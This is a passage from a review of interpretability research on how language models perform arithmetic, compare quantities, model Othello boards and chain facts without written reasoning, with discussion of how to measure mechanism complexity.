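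Baeumel and colleagues suggest that a neuron for even results is part of the units group, and that a neuron for results from 900 to 999 is part of the hundreds group. A small inspection of the most digit-sensitive neurons found examples of both. This would explain many of the heuristics, but not all. A rule about the remainder after division by 3 doesn't belong to any one column, because that remainder depends on every digit.

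Tokenization also affects what a model computes in each pass. Gemma 2 9B reads and writes one digit at a time, so its first pass has to produce only the hundreds digit of a three-digit answer. Baeumel and colleagues found a large hundreds group there, a short-lived tens group, and no units group. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, 2025) describes the resulting errors. Models that write the answer from left to right look only one digit ahead for a carry. In 347 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, which suggests no carry, but the units add up to 12 and raise the tens to 10. A model with one digit of lookahead would start its answer with 5 instead of 6. Although the calculation is spread over several passes, the first pass still relies on a heuristic.

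### Word problems, code and the last token

Llama 3 8B gets 75 per cent of multiplications right when they are written in symbols, 97 per cent in Python code and 65 per cent in word problems. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, asked whether Llama models use different neurons for each format. They ranked the neurons in three models separately for symbols, code and text, and the rankings overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. For addition and subtraction, keeping only the shared neurons in the late MLP layers nearly preserved performance, while removing them quickly destroyed it.

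They also found problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This repaired more than 97 per cent of failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85 per cent of failed multiplications. Copying the same number of random neurons repaired almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share a circuit and that the model fails when this circuit is in the wrong state. That is reasonable, but the copied activity already contains the evidence for the right answer, so the repair would also work if the original fault lay earlier, for instance if the model had misread the word problem.

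The neurons' roles were less stable than their locations. Only 31 per cent of the shared neurons matched exactly the same families of heuristics in all three formats, although partial agreement was well above chance. Either the neurons have somewhat different functions in different formats, or the labels are too crude to describe what they do.

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, used sums of three numbers to study when and where Llama 3 8B does the calculation. For the first 15 layers, they replaced each token's state with its average over many prompts that had the same token in the same place. This kept general information, such as the fact that the prompt is a sum, but removed everything about the *other* numbers. They then let the last position read from the rest of the prompt for only two layers, after which it could no longer read from other positions. The restricted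 model still correctly answered 99.5 per cent of the sums that the full model had got right. The heads that mattered in those two layers included the two that Nikankin and colleagues had found copying the first and second numbers.

So the model doesn't need one natural serial method, which is to work out A + B at B's position and add C later. It could still work step by step at the last position, where about half the layers remain. The number of layers between input and answer sets a tighter limit. The numbers arrive in layers 15 and 16, and by layer 19 the probes that Naganna and colleagues trained could read the right answer in more than half of cases. Accuracy then rose to a peak of 92 per cent at layer 29. Many rules adding evidence would be expected to produce a rough answer within about three layers and improve it over the next ten, but those first layers could still contain a short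 chain of steps.

The restricted model failed almost completely on word problems and Python code, keeping at most 2 per cent of the right answers. This failure and the finding of shared neurons are both consistent with a model that processes each format differently and then calculates with much the same late neurons. Mamidanna and colleagues stopped the tokens from exchanging information in the early layers, an exchange the model probably needs to interpret a story or a program, whereas Naganna and colleagues left the early layers and all the attention heads intact.

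### Comparing quantities

Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m is a simpler case, because two cues, the numerals and the units, explain most of the models' behaviour. Sasaki and colleagues tested seven models on comparisons of lengths and masses and found high accuracy when the difference was clear but much lower accuracy when it was small. Errors were concentrated in cases where the numerals favoured one answer and the units favoured the other.

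They also intervened on the models' activations. They trained a method to find one part of the activations that tracks the difference between the numerals and another that tracks the difference between the units. Then they replaced the first part with its value from a second prompt and the second part with its value from a third. The model's answer tended to change as the new combination predicted, and this worked better than the same experiment with each quantity converted to a common unit. The effect was strongest at the last token of the second quantity, so here too the models combine the information late in the prompt.

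The interventions suggest that the model keeps numerals and units apart and combines them. They don't show that it combines them coarsely, as the heuristic account also claims, because Sasaki and colleagues computed the predicted answers by adding the two differences exactly, which is the correct rule. The evidence for coarse combination comes from the pattern of errors and from the better fit of coarse cues in close comparisons.

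## Addition by rotation, and whether it conflicts with the many-rules account

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) gives a rival account of GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, two of the models in which Nikankin and colleagues found a bag of heuristics. It describes both models as adding numbers by rotating points around circles, an algorithm researchers first found in much smaller networks.

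### Adding on a clock face

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number. On a clock, five hours after nine is two, because 14 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add pairs of numbers modulo 113, using 30 per cent of all possible pairs. It learned to answer nearly all the other pairs correctly, and the researchers worked out its method from its weights.

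The network turns each number into an angle and stores the angle's cosine and sine, which give the position of a point on a circle. It then combines the two points with the standard identities:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

Modulo 12, each unit is worth 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°:

cos(x + y) = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

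sin(x + y) = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

These are the coordinates of 60°, or two o'clock. The network doesn't have to subtract 12, because passing the top of the circle has the same effect.

The network scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the result. In the example, 2 scores 1 and its neighbours, 1 and 3, score 0.87, so the margin is small. A second clock on which each unit turns the hand by 150° would give those neighbours −0.87. Adding the two clocks' scores gives the right answer a total of 2 and every other candidate at most 1. Modulo 113, the margin from a single clock would be only about 0.0015, and the network learned to use five clocks.

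This method, now known as the *Clock algorithm*, is exact, and it needs little serial depth because all the clocks run in parallel. Nanda and colleagues confirmed it by ablation. Removing any of the five frequencies made the network's predictions worse, while removing everything else made them slightly better. When they kept only the part of the neurons' activity that the identities predict, the network's loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are, fell by 77 per cent.

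Other small networks learn a variant called the *Pizza algorithm*. According to *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), these networks add the two points as arrows instead of adding their angles. The combined arrow for 9 and 5 lies along the line halfway between 270° and 150°, so later parts of the network have to double its angle.

### Slow waves for size, fast waves for remainders

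In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that a language model uses circles to add, although ordinary addition doesn't wrap around and so has no obvious need for them. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model, to add numbers up to 260, and used the logit lens to see which answers each layer promoted. For 15 + 93, one MLP layer raised the scores of all even numbers, while many other layers favoured numbers close to 108.

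Both patterns are waves along the number line. A fast wave, which repeats every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, picks out a remainder. A slow wave has one broad peak and gives the approximate size. The five strongest waves together were enough to pick out 108.

The team then filtered slow or fast waves out of different parts of the model, which normally got 99.7 per cent of sums right:

| Filtered part | Accuracy without slow waves | Accuracy without fast waves |
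|---|---|---|
| MLP layers | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Attention layers | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The model made the expected kinds of errors. Without slow waves in the MLP layers, it was off by 10, 50 or 100 but usually got the last digit right. Without fast waves in the attention layers, it was off by less than 6.

The fast waves come from pretraining on ordinary text. GPT-2-XL trained on addition alone didn't develop them. Its accuracy reached only 94.4 per cent, and its wrong answers were often off by one. The smaller GPT-2 reached 54 per cent when trained from scratch, but 100 per cent when the researchers gave it number vectors from a pretrained model and kept them fixed.

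### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the whole algorithm in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, without any fine-tuning. They used sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and modelled the state that represents a number a as:

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

C is a matrix fitted to the model's activations. The formula describes a number by its position on one straight line and four circles, nine values in all. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, so the paper calls the whole structure a generalised helix.

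The researchers tested the formula by activation patching. They gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's state with the one the formula gives for the right number. At the best layer, this raised the correct answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the model's real state for the right number. Keeping only the nine directions in which the real states vary most raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to 80 per cent of the numbers also worked on the other 20 per cent, but one fitted to the numbers in shuffled order didn't.

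In GPT-J the computation has three stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. The researchers also replaced the inputs to the most important 1 per cent of neurons with formulas made of linear and periodic terms. This preserved about 75 per cent of the performance those neurons gave with their real inputs.

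Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the middle stage of the calculation, where they suspect the MLPs use the trigonometric identities. The helix for a + b explains less of the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models, and they think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm. When GPT-J multiplies a number by 1.5, the helix does worse than the nine main directions, so GPT-J's number vectors probably contain more structure than the formula includes.

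GPT-J gets 19.5 per cent of these sums wrong. When its wrong answer is a number, that number is off by exactly 10 about 74 per cent of the time. A missed carry would be the natural explanation, but answers that were 10 too low were not significantly associated with units digits that required a carry. The researchers instead blame the last stage, in which the model reads the answer off the helix. A simplified version of 36 + 59, with equal weight on each circle, shows why errors of 10 are so easy to make:

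| Candidate | Periods 2, 5 and 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 85 or 105 | 3.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 94 or 96 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 195 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

Numbers that are 10 apart have the same position on all three fast circles, so a small error in the slow circle is enough to change the answer. Only the straight line separates 95 from 195.

A straight line fits GPT-J's number vectors almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.997, but adding along the line alone gives the right answer for less than 20 per cent of sums up to 100, while GPT-J gets more than 80 per cent of them right. Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that the circles protect the model from small errors in its number vectors.

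### Two paths for 36 + 59

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a stand-in for the model's MLP layers out of features that people can interpret, then traced which features activated which others. For 36 + 59, two paths ran in parallel:

- **Rough size.** A feature for adding something near 57 fed into one for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which fed into "the sum is near 92".
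- **Last digit.** Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 fed into a feature for that combination, which fed into "the sum ends in 5".

The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the rough path can be off by a few units without causing an error. If it had produced 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85, an error of 10 like GPT-J's.

The feature that combines 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and the model also uses it outside explicit arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected.

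Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But when they traced the answer 95 in that conversation, they found the same features as before. They explain the mismatch by saying that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately develops the mechanism that does the addition. A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence of what happens in the forward pass.

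This study relies on an imperfect stand-in model, and the researchers estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also call both paths heuristics, although a reliable rule for the last digit is an exact part of addition.

### Heuristics or parts of one algorithm

The two accounts describe much of the same behavior. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 contributes something like a slow wave, and a neuron for even results contributes something like a fast one. Nobody in this debate has found a model using the school method of carrying from column to column. The accounts differ on whether the cues are separate rules that together usually give the right answer, or parts of one exact parallel method.

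The case for heuristics starts with the individual neurons, each of which narrows down the answer without determining it. Many also don't fire on all the inputs they should. An exact rotation would give no errors, but GPT-J gets about one sum in five wrong. The formula for its neurons captures only three quarters of their performance, and nobody has isolated the step in GPT-J that would make the method exact.

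The reply is that an exact method can also consist of parts that are individually vague, like the remainders in Goodfire's addition module. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that small networks learn an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, the result that remainders for suitable divisors together determine any number up to a certain size. Each neuron responds to a group of neighbouring points on one of the circles, and only the correct answer fits all the groups well. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The Clock and Pizza algorithms are both special cases of this method. On this view, a single neuron can't show whether the method is exact, because exactness depends on how all the neurons' contributions add up.

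Feucht and colleagues provide the best evidence on this from a large model. Their 28 addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. In questions about hours, one of the period-5 neurons combines a signal for hours that are multiples of 5 with a signal for offsets that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. This rule looks arbitrary only in isolation. Each neuron in the group adds a vector to the residual stream, and the combined direction of these vectors represents the sum's remainder after division by 5, which is 2 for 18 + 4.

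These neurons may also perform part of the missing multiplication. Each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two projections of the residual stream. In questions about hours, weekdays and months, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one number from one projection and the other number from the other, which is the form of the products in the trigonometric identities. But in plain addition, all 28 mix the two numbers in both projections.

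Llama 3.1 8B uses this parallel addition as the first step of a serial procedure. When asked for the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14, then converts 14 to February in later layers. Feucht and colleagues moved the intermediate result from months questions into ordinary addition prompts. Even for questions the model had answered incorrectly, the correct sum appeared in 63 per cent of these tests. The model sometimes answered 114 instead of 14, as expected from circles that repeat every 100.

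The two readings make different predictions:

| | Separate heuristics | One parallel algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Concentrated on inputs with weak support from the rules | Off by a whole period, or close to a boundary between answers |
| Unseen numbers | Failures where training left no suitable rule | Correct answers across the range the circles cover |
| Ablation | Damage on the inputs to which the removed rule applies | Confusion between answers that the removed period told apart |

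The pattern of errors fits the rotation algorithm. Zhou and colleagues found that 93 per cent of GPT-J's errors on their sums were multiples of 10, as were all of GPT-4's. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, cites a finding that a model's arithmetic accuracy can be predicted from how closely its output representation follows sine waves. But a bag of heuristics with good last-digit rules and poor range rules would also produce errors that are multiples of 10. An imprecise rotation, viewed neuron by neuron, would also look like the weak support that Nikankin and colleagues saw behind failed sums.

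In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers and found that it represents the carry as a continuous quantity. In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the tens and units contribute 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 to the hundreds column, which the model has to round down to 1. Errors cluster where this quantity is close to a whole number, where a little noise can change the carry. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports a related weakness in leading models from 2025. Misaligned digits and wrong carries in columns that add up to 9 or 10 made up 63 per cent of GPT-5's errors and 92 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. These models write long answers over several forward passes, though, so the results don't bear directly on how a model adds two small numbers in a single pass.

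The ablation results also do not clearly favour either account. Switching off the 28 neurons reduced Llama's accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent. Switching off only the two neurons that track odd and even moved probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. The rotation algorithm would cause this shift, but so would a bag of heuristics that includes a rule for even numbers. A sharper test would switch off one neuron in a group and check whether the answer moves toward the specific wrong remainder that the remaining arrows indicate.

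The 28 neurons also explain how the model computes remainders better than they explain how it computes size. When Feucht and colleagues kept them and switched off the rest of that MLP layer, accuracy was still 86 per cent, and most of the drop came from sums of two large numbers. They think they missed some neurons with long periods. The evidence that Llama uses an exact method is therefore stronger for the last digit than for the rest of the number.

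The most informative test would use unseen numbers, but a language model has probably seen most two-digit sums in training. The 20 per cent of numbers that Kantamneni and Tegmark held out were new to their formula but not to GPT-J. Longer numbers are easier to keep out of training. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) describes a Llama 3.2 1B model, fine-tuned on arithmetic, that represented the last digits of both inputs but hardly represented the last digit of their sum. Even when its representation of the sum's last digit improved, accuracy collapsed on numbers with more digits than those in training. This is evidence against a general procedure for addition, but not against an exact method for small numbers, because a circle with a period of 100 carries no information about thousands.

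The answer may also differ from model to model. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) compares models trained on addition from scratch and finds that the tokenizer affects whether they learn circular representations. If an answer spans several tokens, the model has to compute each token as a sum modulo 1,000, and it learns circular representations. If the whole answer is a single token, several strategies work, and the representation the model learns depends on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts its weights. The bag-of-heuristics and helix accounts are both based only on sums with single-token answers.

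## When a simple function has a complicated mechanism

A few lines of code can add any two numbers, yet Llama 3 8B uses thousands of neurons to add numbers up to 300. The complexity of a *function* is the length of its shortest description, such as the shortest program that gives the right output for every input. The complexity of a *mechanism* is the length of the shortest full account of how a particular network gets those outputs. A mechanism can be more complicated than its function by any amount, but it can't be much simpler, because a full account of the mechanism can be run as a program and so also describes the function.

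Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, use the function |x|, which drops a number's minus sign. Two ReLU neurons are enough to compute it:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Two neurons can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x = −3, the first gives 0 and the second gives 3. Now add 49 pairs of neurons that cancel, such as ReLU(x − 0.3) − ReLU(x − 0.3), each pair with its own offset. The network now has 100 neurons, but its output is the same for every input, so testing outputs can't distinguish it from the original. Two networks of the same size can also compute the same function in different ways. In k · (ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)), one weight sets the slope on both sides, while a · ReLU(x) + b · ReLU(−x) has a separate weight for each side and is symmetric only because a and b happen to be equal.

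A mechanism can also change while the outputs on the training data stay the same. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on division modulo 97. It fitted the training problems within 1,000 steps, got almost none of the other problems right for tens of thousands of steps, and then passed 99 per cent accuracy on them at about step 79,000. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the network's description length typically falls during grokking.

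### Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, a player may place a piece on an empty square if a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of the opponent's pieces runs from that square to one of the player's own. The pieces in between change colour. Othello-GPT is an 8-layer transformer with 25 million parameters that learned to predict legal moves from lists of moves in random games. Its input never includes the board, but linear probes can read the state of each square from its activations. When researchers edit the activations so that the probes show a different board, the model predicts moves that are legal on that board.

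In 2024, a team looked for the intermediate steps. Their best guess was that the model uses a bag of independent heuristics, although they couldn't rule out a short algorithm running alongside them.

Their main example for the first half of the job, working out the board, is a neuron in layer 1. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron shifts the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 toward belonging to that player. An earlier neuron blocks it if B4 is empty. The rule doesn't carry over to other parts of the board. It also ignores who owns B4 and C4, so it sometimes fires when it shouldn't, and the model needs more layers to get those squares right. Across the early layers, the probes' reading of a square often swings back and forth, as one would expect if many unreliable rules were correcting one another. But the team trained those probes on layer 6, so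 some of the swinging could come from using them on layers they don't fit.

For the second half, choosing legal moves, the team found 610 neurons that each detect a group of board patterns that make a move legal. Across 60,000 positions, these neurons had an F1-score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, above 0.99. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, and neurons in layers 4 to 6 that each serve a single move covered 75 per cent of them at this standard. Switching off a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5 per cent on average, whereas switching one off in the last layer raised it by 15 per cent. The team thinks the last layer evens out the probabilities of the legal moves because the model trained on random games.

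The model's top prediction is still an illegal move about 0.01 per cent of the time, a mistake that a short program would never make. The team suspected that the heuristics handle some rare positions badly, but hadn't checked.

The evidence for heuristics is much stronger for the first half than for the second. The A4 rule is plainly a heuristic, but the pattern neurons are nearly exact, and the figure of 1,036 comes from writing out the game's single rule for every square, direction and line length. (A corner, for example, has three directions with six possible lengths each, giving 18.) These neurons look like one short rule copied to every place it could apply, and a network that has to check the whole board in one pass needs many copies of the check anyway.

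Even for the first half, the fair comparison is with the shortest mechanism that fits into Othello-GPT's eight layers, and nobody knows how long that is. The short program doesn't fit, because it replays the game move by move, which can take 60 steps. The early layers also can't use the finished board from an earlier move, because it exists only in late layers.

### Proof length as a measure

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose a way to measure this gap. If a mechanism is simple and a researcher understands it, a short proof should be enough to guarantee how well the network performs. Each of their proofs shows that a network's accuracy over all inputs is at least some value. The proof combines a general argument with a calculation on the network's weights, and they use the number of operations in that calculation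 as a proxy for the proof's length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for testing both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation, however the explanation was produced.

The team trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer with one attention head and no MLP, and they got 99.92 per cent of inputs right on average. The head gives about 3.4 times more attention to a number than to the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to. Given 12, 40, 7 and 25, it attends almost entirely to 40.

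| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Check only simplified inputs | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Use the whole account of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

The last column gives how many numbers one would still have to look up to describe the model's behaviour if the proof's assumptions hold. The first proof has no assumptions, so the description requires 64 scores for each of 16.8 million inputs.

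The second proof uses the fact that the model's output is a sum of contributions from separate paths. If the model is right on inputs made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other, it is also right on mixtures of those inputs. For the input 12, 40, 7, 25, the proof checks inputs that contain 40 and 25 with either 12 or 7, but not both.

The third proof avoids even this list of triples by relying on the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. It sets everything this account leaves out to its most harmful values, instead of to zero or an average, which Gross and colleagues call a *pessimal ablation*. Shorter proofs therefore give weaker guarantees. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was stronger for models that matched the simple account more closely.

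The copying step was one of two things the team couldn't compress. The head has to copy 64 different numbers through a 32-dimensional space. Because the team didn't understand how it does this, their proofs had to multiply out the weight matrices in full.

The other problem was noise. The attention scores come from a product of several matrices. The full product is very simple, with one component about 620 times larger than the next. But a proof that simplifies each matrix separately has to assume that the small errors combine in the worst possible way. The error bound is then orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee is worthless. In the actual network the errors don't combine this way, and Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation of why they don't.

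Proof length is only an upper limit on a mechanism's complexity, because someone may find a better proof. One algebraic trick for bounding sums raised the third proof's guarantee from 35 to 70 per cent, with about the same amount of computation and no change to the network. The method has also been hard to extend. The 2024 work covers one-layer models without MLPs, and its proofs brought no new insight into how those models work.

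### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw identical-looking pictures of a skull. The first comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. A small network draws each picture by turning each pixel's coordinates into a colour, and an evolutionary algorithm varies the network from one generation to the next. One line of descent led to the skull. To make the second network, the researchers rebuilt the first in ordinary layers, gave a copy random weights, and trained the copy by gradient descent to draw the same skull.

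Each network's only input is a position, so the activity of any neuron can be drawn as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists. Its neurons produce only 24 distinct patterns, and separate neurons handle features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network's patterns are irregular and become symmetric only at the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can make the skull open its mouth or wink, whereas doing so in the trained network distorts the picture.

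Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because several disconnected pieces handle the same regularity, and entangled because things that should vary independently affect each other. They hypothesise that training toward a fixed objective tends to produce such representations. They call the opposite a *unified factored representation*, and point out that it need not be the shortest one, since the most compressed network for the skull might have no separate control for winking.

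The difference shows up when training continues. Lehman and Stanley repeatedly trained networks for |x| toward a new slope and back, using only inputs of zero or more, then measured the error on negative inputs. Hand-built symmetric networks had much lower error than networks trained from scratch, and evolved picture networks had a similar advantage. But if the new slope was too far from the old one, training could break the symmetric networks too.

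### From skulls to language models

Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models are fractured in the same way. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but got 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong every time. They conclude that it used different algorithms for different objects, and also cite the arithmetic neurons and Othello-GPT. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, and they acknowledge that it may have unified its procedures or simply covered more cases.

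GPT-3's failure is weak evidence against a single procedure for addition, because such a procedure would also fail if an earlier part of the model misread the text about chickens. Naganna and colleagues' repairs of failed sums in Llama suggest this explanation. The arithmetic neurons may also be parts of one parallel method.

There are also several problems with treating the skull as a model of language:

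- **The comparison favours the evolved network.** Picbreeder's visitors kept choosing networks whose variations they found interesting, and the weight test rewards much the same property.
- **The trained network saw one picture.** It had little to gain from a general notion of symmetry, while a language model meets the same regularity in many texts. Kumar and colleagues suggest training on many skulls but haven't tried it. They expect fracture to persist wherever data is scarce, including at the frontiers of knowledge.
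- **The architecture is different.** These are small MLPs, with no attention and no residual stream.

The architecture matters even among small MLPs. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeatedly removed neurons that nearly duplicated others and retrained the rest. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetric patterns. They then changed each weight slightly and had a vision-language model judge whether the network's picture still showed the same object. Some weights in their networks passed, but none did in networks that three standard pruning methods had cut to the same size. For each picture, the share that passed was highest at a particular intermediate depth. Do and colleagues left out transformers because it is unclear what a well-organised solution would look like in one.

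Gradient descent can also find tidier solutions when training encourages them. Sheppard and colleagues added a penalty that makes a network's activations easy for a second, small network to compress. Their picture networks became more regular, though not in every run. On division modulo 97, the best version cut the median time to generalise from 98,000 steps to 8,000.

Sheppard and colleagues describe the evidence for language models as mixed. Researchers have found orderly internal structures for counting, colours and days of the week, yet GPT-5 follows instructions 18.3 per cent less well when a prompt is changed in ways that preserve its meaning. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that models represent well-covered topics cleanly and sparsely covered ones badly. That would fit both findings, but nobody has tested it directly. Lehman and Stanley co-authored both the original skull paper and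 this one, so much of the case for the hypothesis comes from one group of researchers.

### The network or the description

Sometimes the complexity comes from the researcher's labels. In early work on Othello-GPT, researchers labelled each square black, white or empty, and only nonlinear probes could decode the board. Later researchers labelled the squares as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and linear probes became almost perfectly accurate on the same network.

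Choosing neurons as the unit of analysis can cause the same problem, because neurons are only one coordinate system for a layer's activity. Kumar and colleagues checked this for the skull by redrawing each layer along its directions of greatest variation. The trained network looked slightly more orderly, but still far less orderly than the evolved one. They also changed weights along random directions, which doesn't favour any coordinate system, and still got distortions. These checks don't cover every redescription, but they make it likely that the disorder is in the network.

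A different test applies to a long list of rules, namely whether a short program could print the list. Complexity theorists apply a similar test to logic circuits. They call a family of circuits *uniform* if one program can generate the circuit for every input size, so a large parallel circuit can still count as one algorithm. Othello's 1,036 move patterns pass because a single rule generates them all. The rule about A4 hasn't passed so far, because the team found no general rule that implies it.

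These checks can show that a mechanism is simple by finding a short description that predicts what the network does, including under intervention. They can't show that a mechanism is complicated, because no general method can find the shortest description of an arbitrary program, so a short description may exist even if no one has found it. Sheppard and colleagues accept that researchers can't yet tell a badly organised network from one that is well organised in an unfamiliar way. The skull is the better-supported case of real disorder, because the researchers could compare its network with a tidy one that had the same output. No one has such a network for Othello-GPT or for a language model.

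## Chaining facts without writing the steps down

Addition has an exact parallel method, so a correct sum doesn't show whether a model works in steps. Questions that chain facts are a better test. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". A model has to identify the performer, John Lennon, before it can look up his wife, Yoko Ono. Lennon is the *bridge entity*, the unstated intermediate answer. Researchers call each link in the chain a *hop*, so this is a two-hop question.

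In symbols, the answer is r₂(r₁(e₁)), where e₁ is the song, r₁ gives a work's performer and r₂ gives a person's spouse. The input to r₂ is the output of r₁, so the two lookups can't run in parallel. A model can avoid doing them in sequence only by storing the combined fact that the spouse of Imagine's performer is Yoko Ono, and the storage needed grows quickly with the number of hops. A model that stores 20 facts about each entity would need 400 stored answers per entity for two-hop questions and 8,000 for three-hop questions.

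In these tests the model has to answer immediately, without a chain of thought, so any intermediate step has to happen in its activations. Researchers call this *latent reasoning*.

### Right answers without the bridge entity

A correct answer is only weak evidence that the model found the bridge entity. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intended bridge entity is 1984, but a model can answer correctly without it if Johansson's name often appeared near "United States" in the training data, or if the model guesses a common country.

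Biran and colleagues screened for this by deleting parts of each question. If a model still answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is", they dropped the question for that model. Yang and colleagues added a stricter filter, removing every question whose first and last entities appear together in any of about 4.8 billion documents. In an older set of questions about celebrities, 85 per cent of the entity pairs appeared together at least once in a single public collection of training text.

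When Yang and colleagues left out these precautions, the models' scores were about three times as high. Shortcuts probably explain much of that difference. However, entities that appear together in many documents also tend to be famous, and models may combine well-known facts more easily, which could also have raised the scores.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

In the first large study, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for internal signs of each hop instead of counting right answers. They tested three sizes of Llama 2 on 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

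To test the first hop, they changed the song from "Thriller" to "Superstition" and used the logit lens to check whether the first token of Stevie Wonder's name became more likely at the end of the title. At the best layer, the token became more likely in 71 per cent of cases in the 7B model and 78 per cent in the 70B model, compared with 50 per cent by chance. To test the second hop, they nudged the activations toward Stevie Wonder and checked whether the output moved closer to the model's output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The output moved closer in 64 per cent of cases in the 7B model and 61 per cent in the 70B model. The larger model was better at finding the bridge entity but no better at using it.

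The 7B model passed both tests in at most 46 per cent of cases, against 25 per cent expected by chance. Pass rates were much higher than average for some kinds of question, and on 12 of the 52 kinds the 70B model passed both tests more than 64 per cent of the time.

The later, shortcut-free test counted right answers among questions for which the model knew both separate facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 8.4 per cent right and GPT-4o got 7.6 per cent, although GPT-4o reached 92.8 per cent with a chain of thought. The type of bridge entity made an enormous difference:

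| Bridge entity | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6.7% | 5.7% |

About 96 per cent of the 7,232 questions chain facts through a year, so the overall score almost entirely reflects performance on those questions. The high score for countries comes from at most 166 questions. Yang and colleagues suspect that models do well on countries because training text often presents facts about a country together or already combined.

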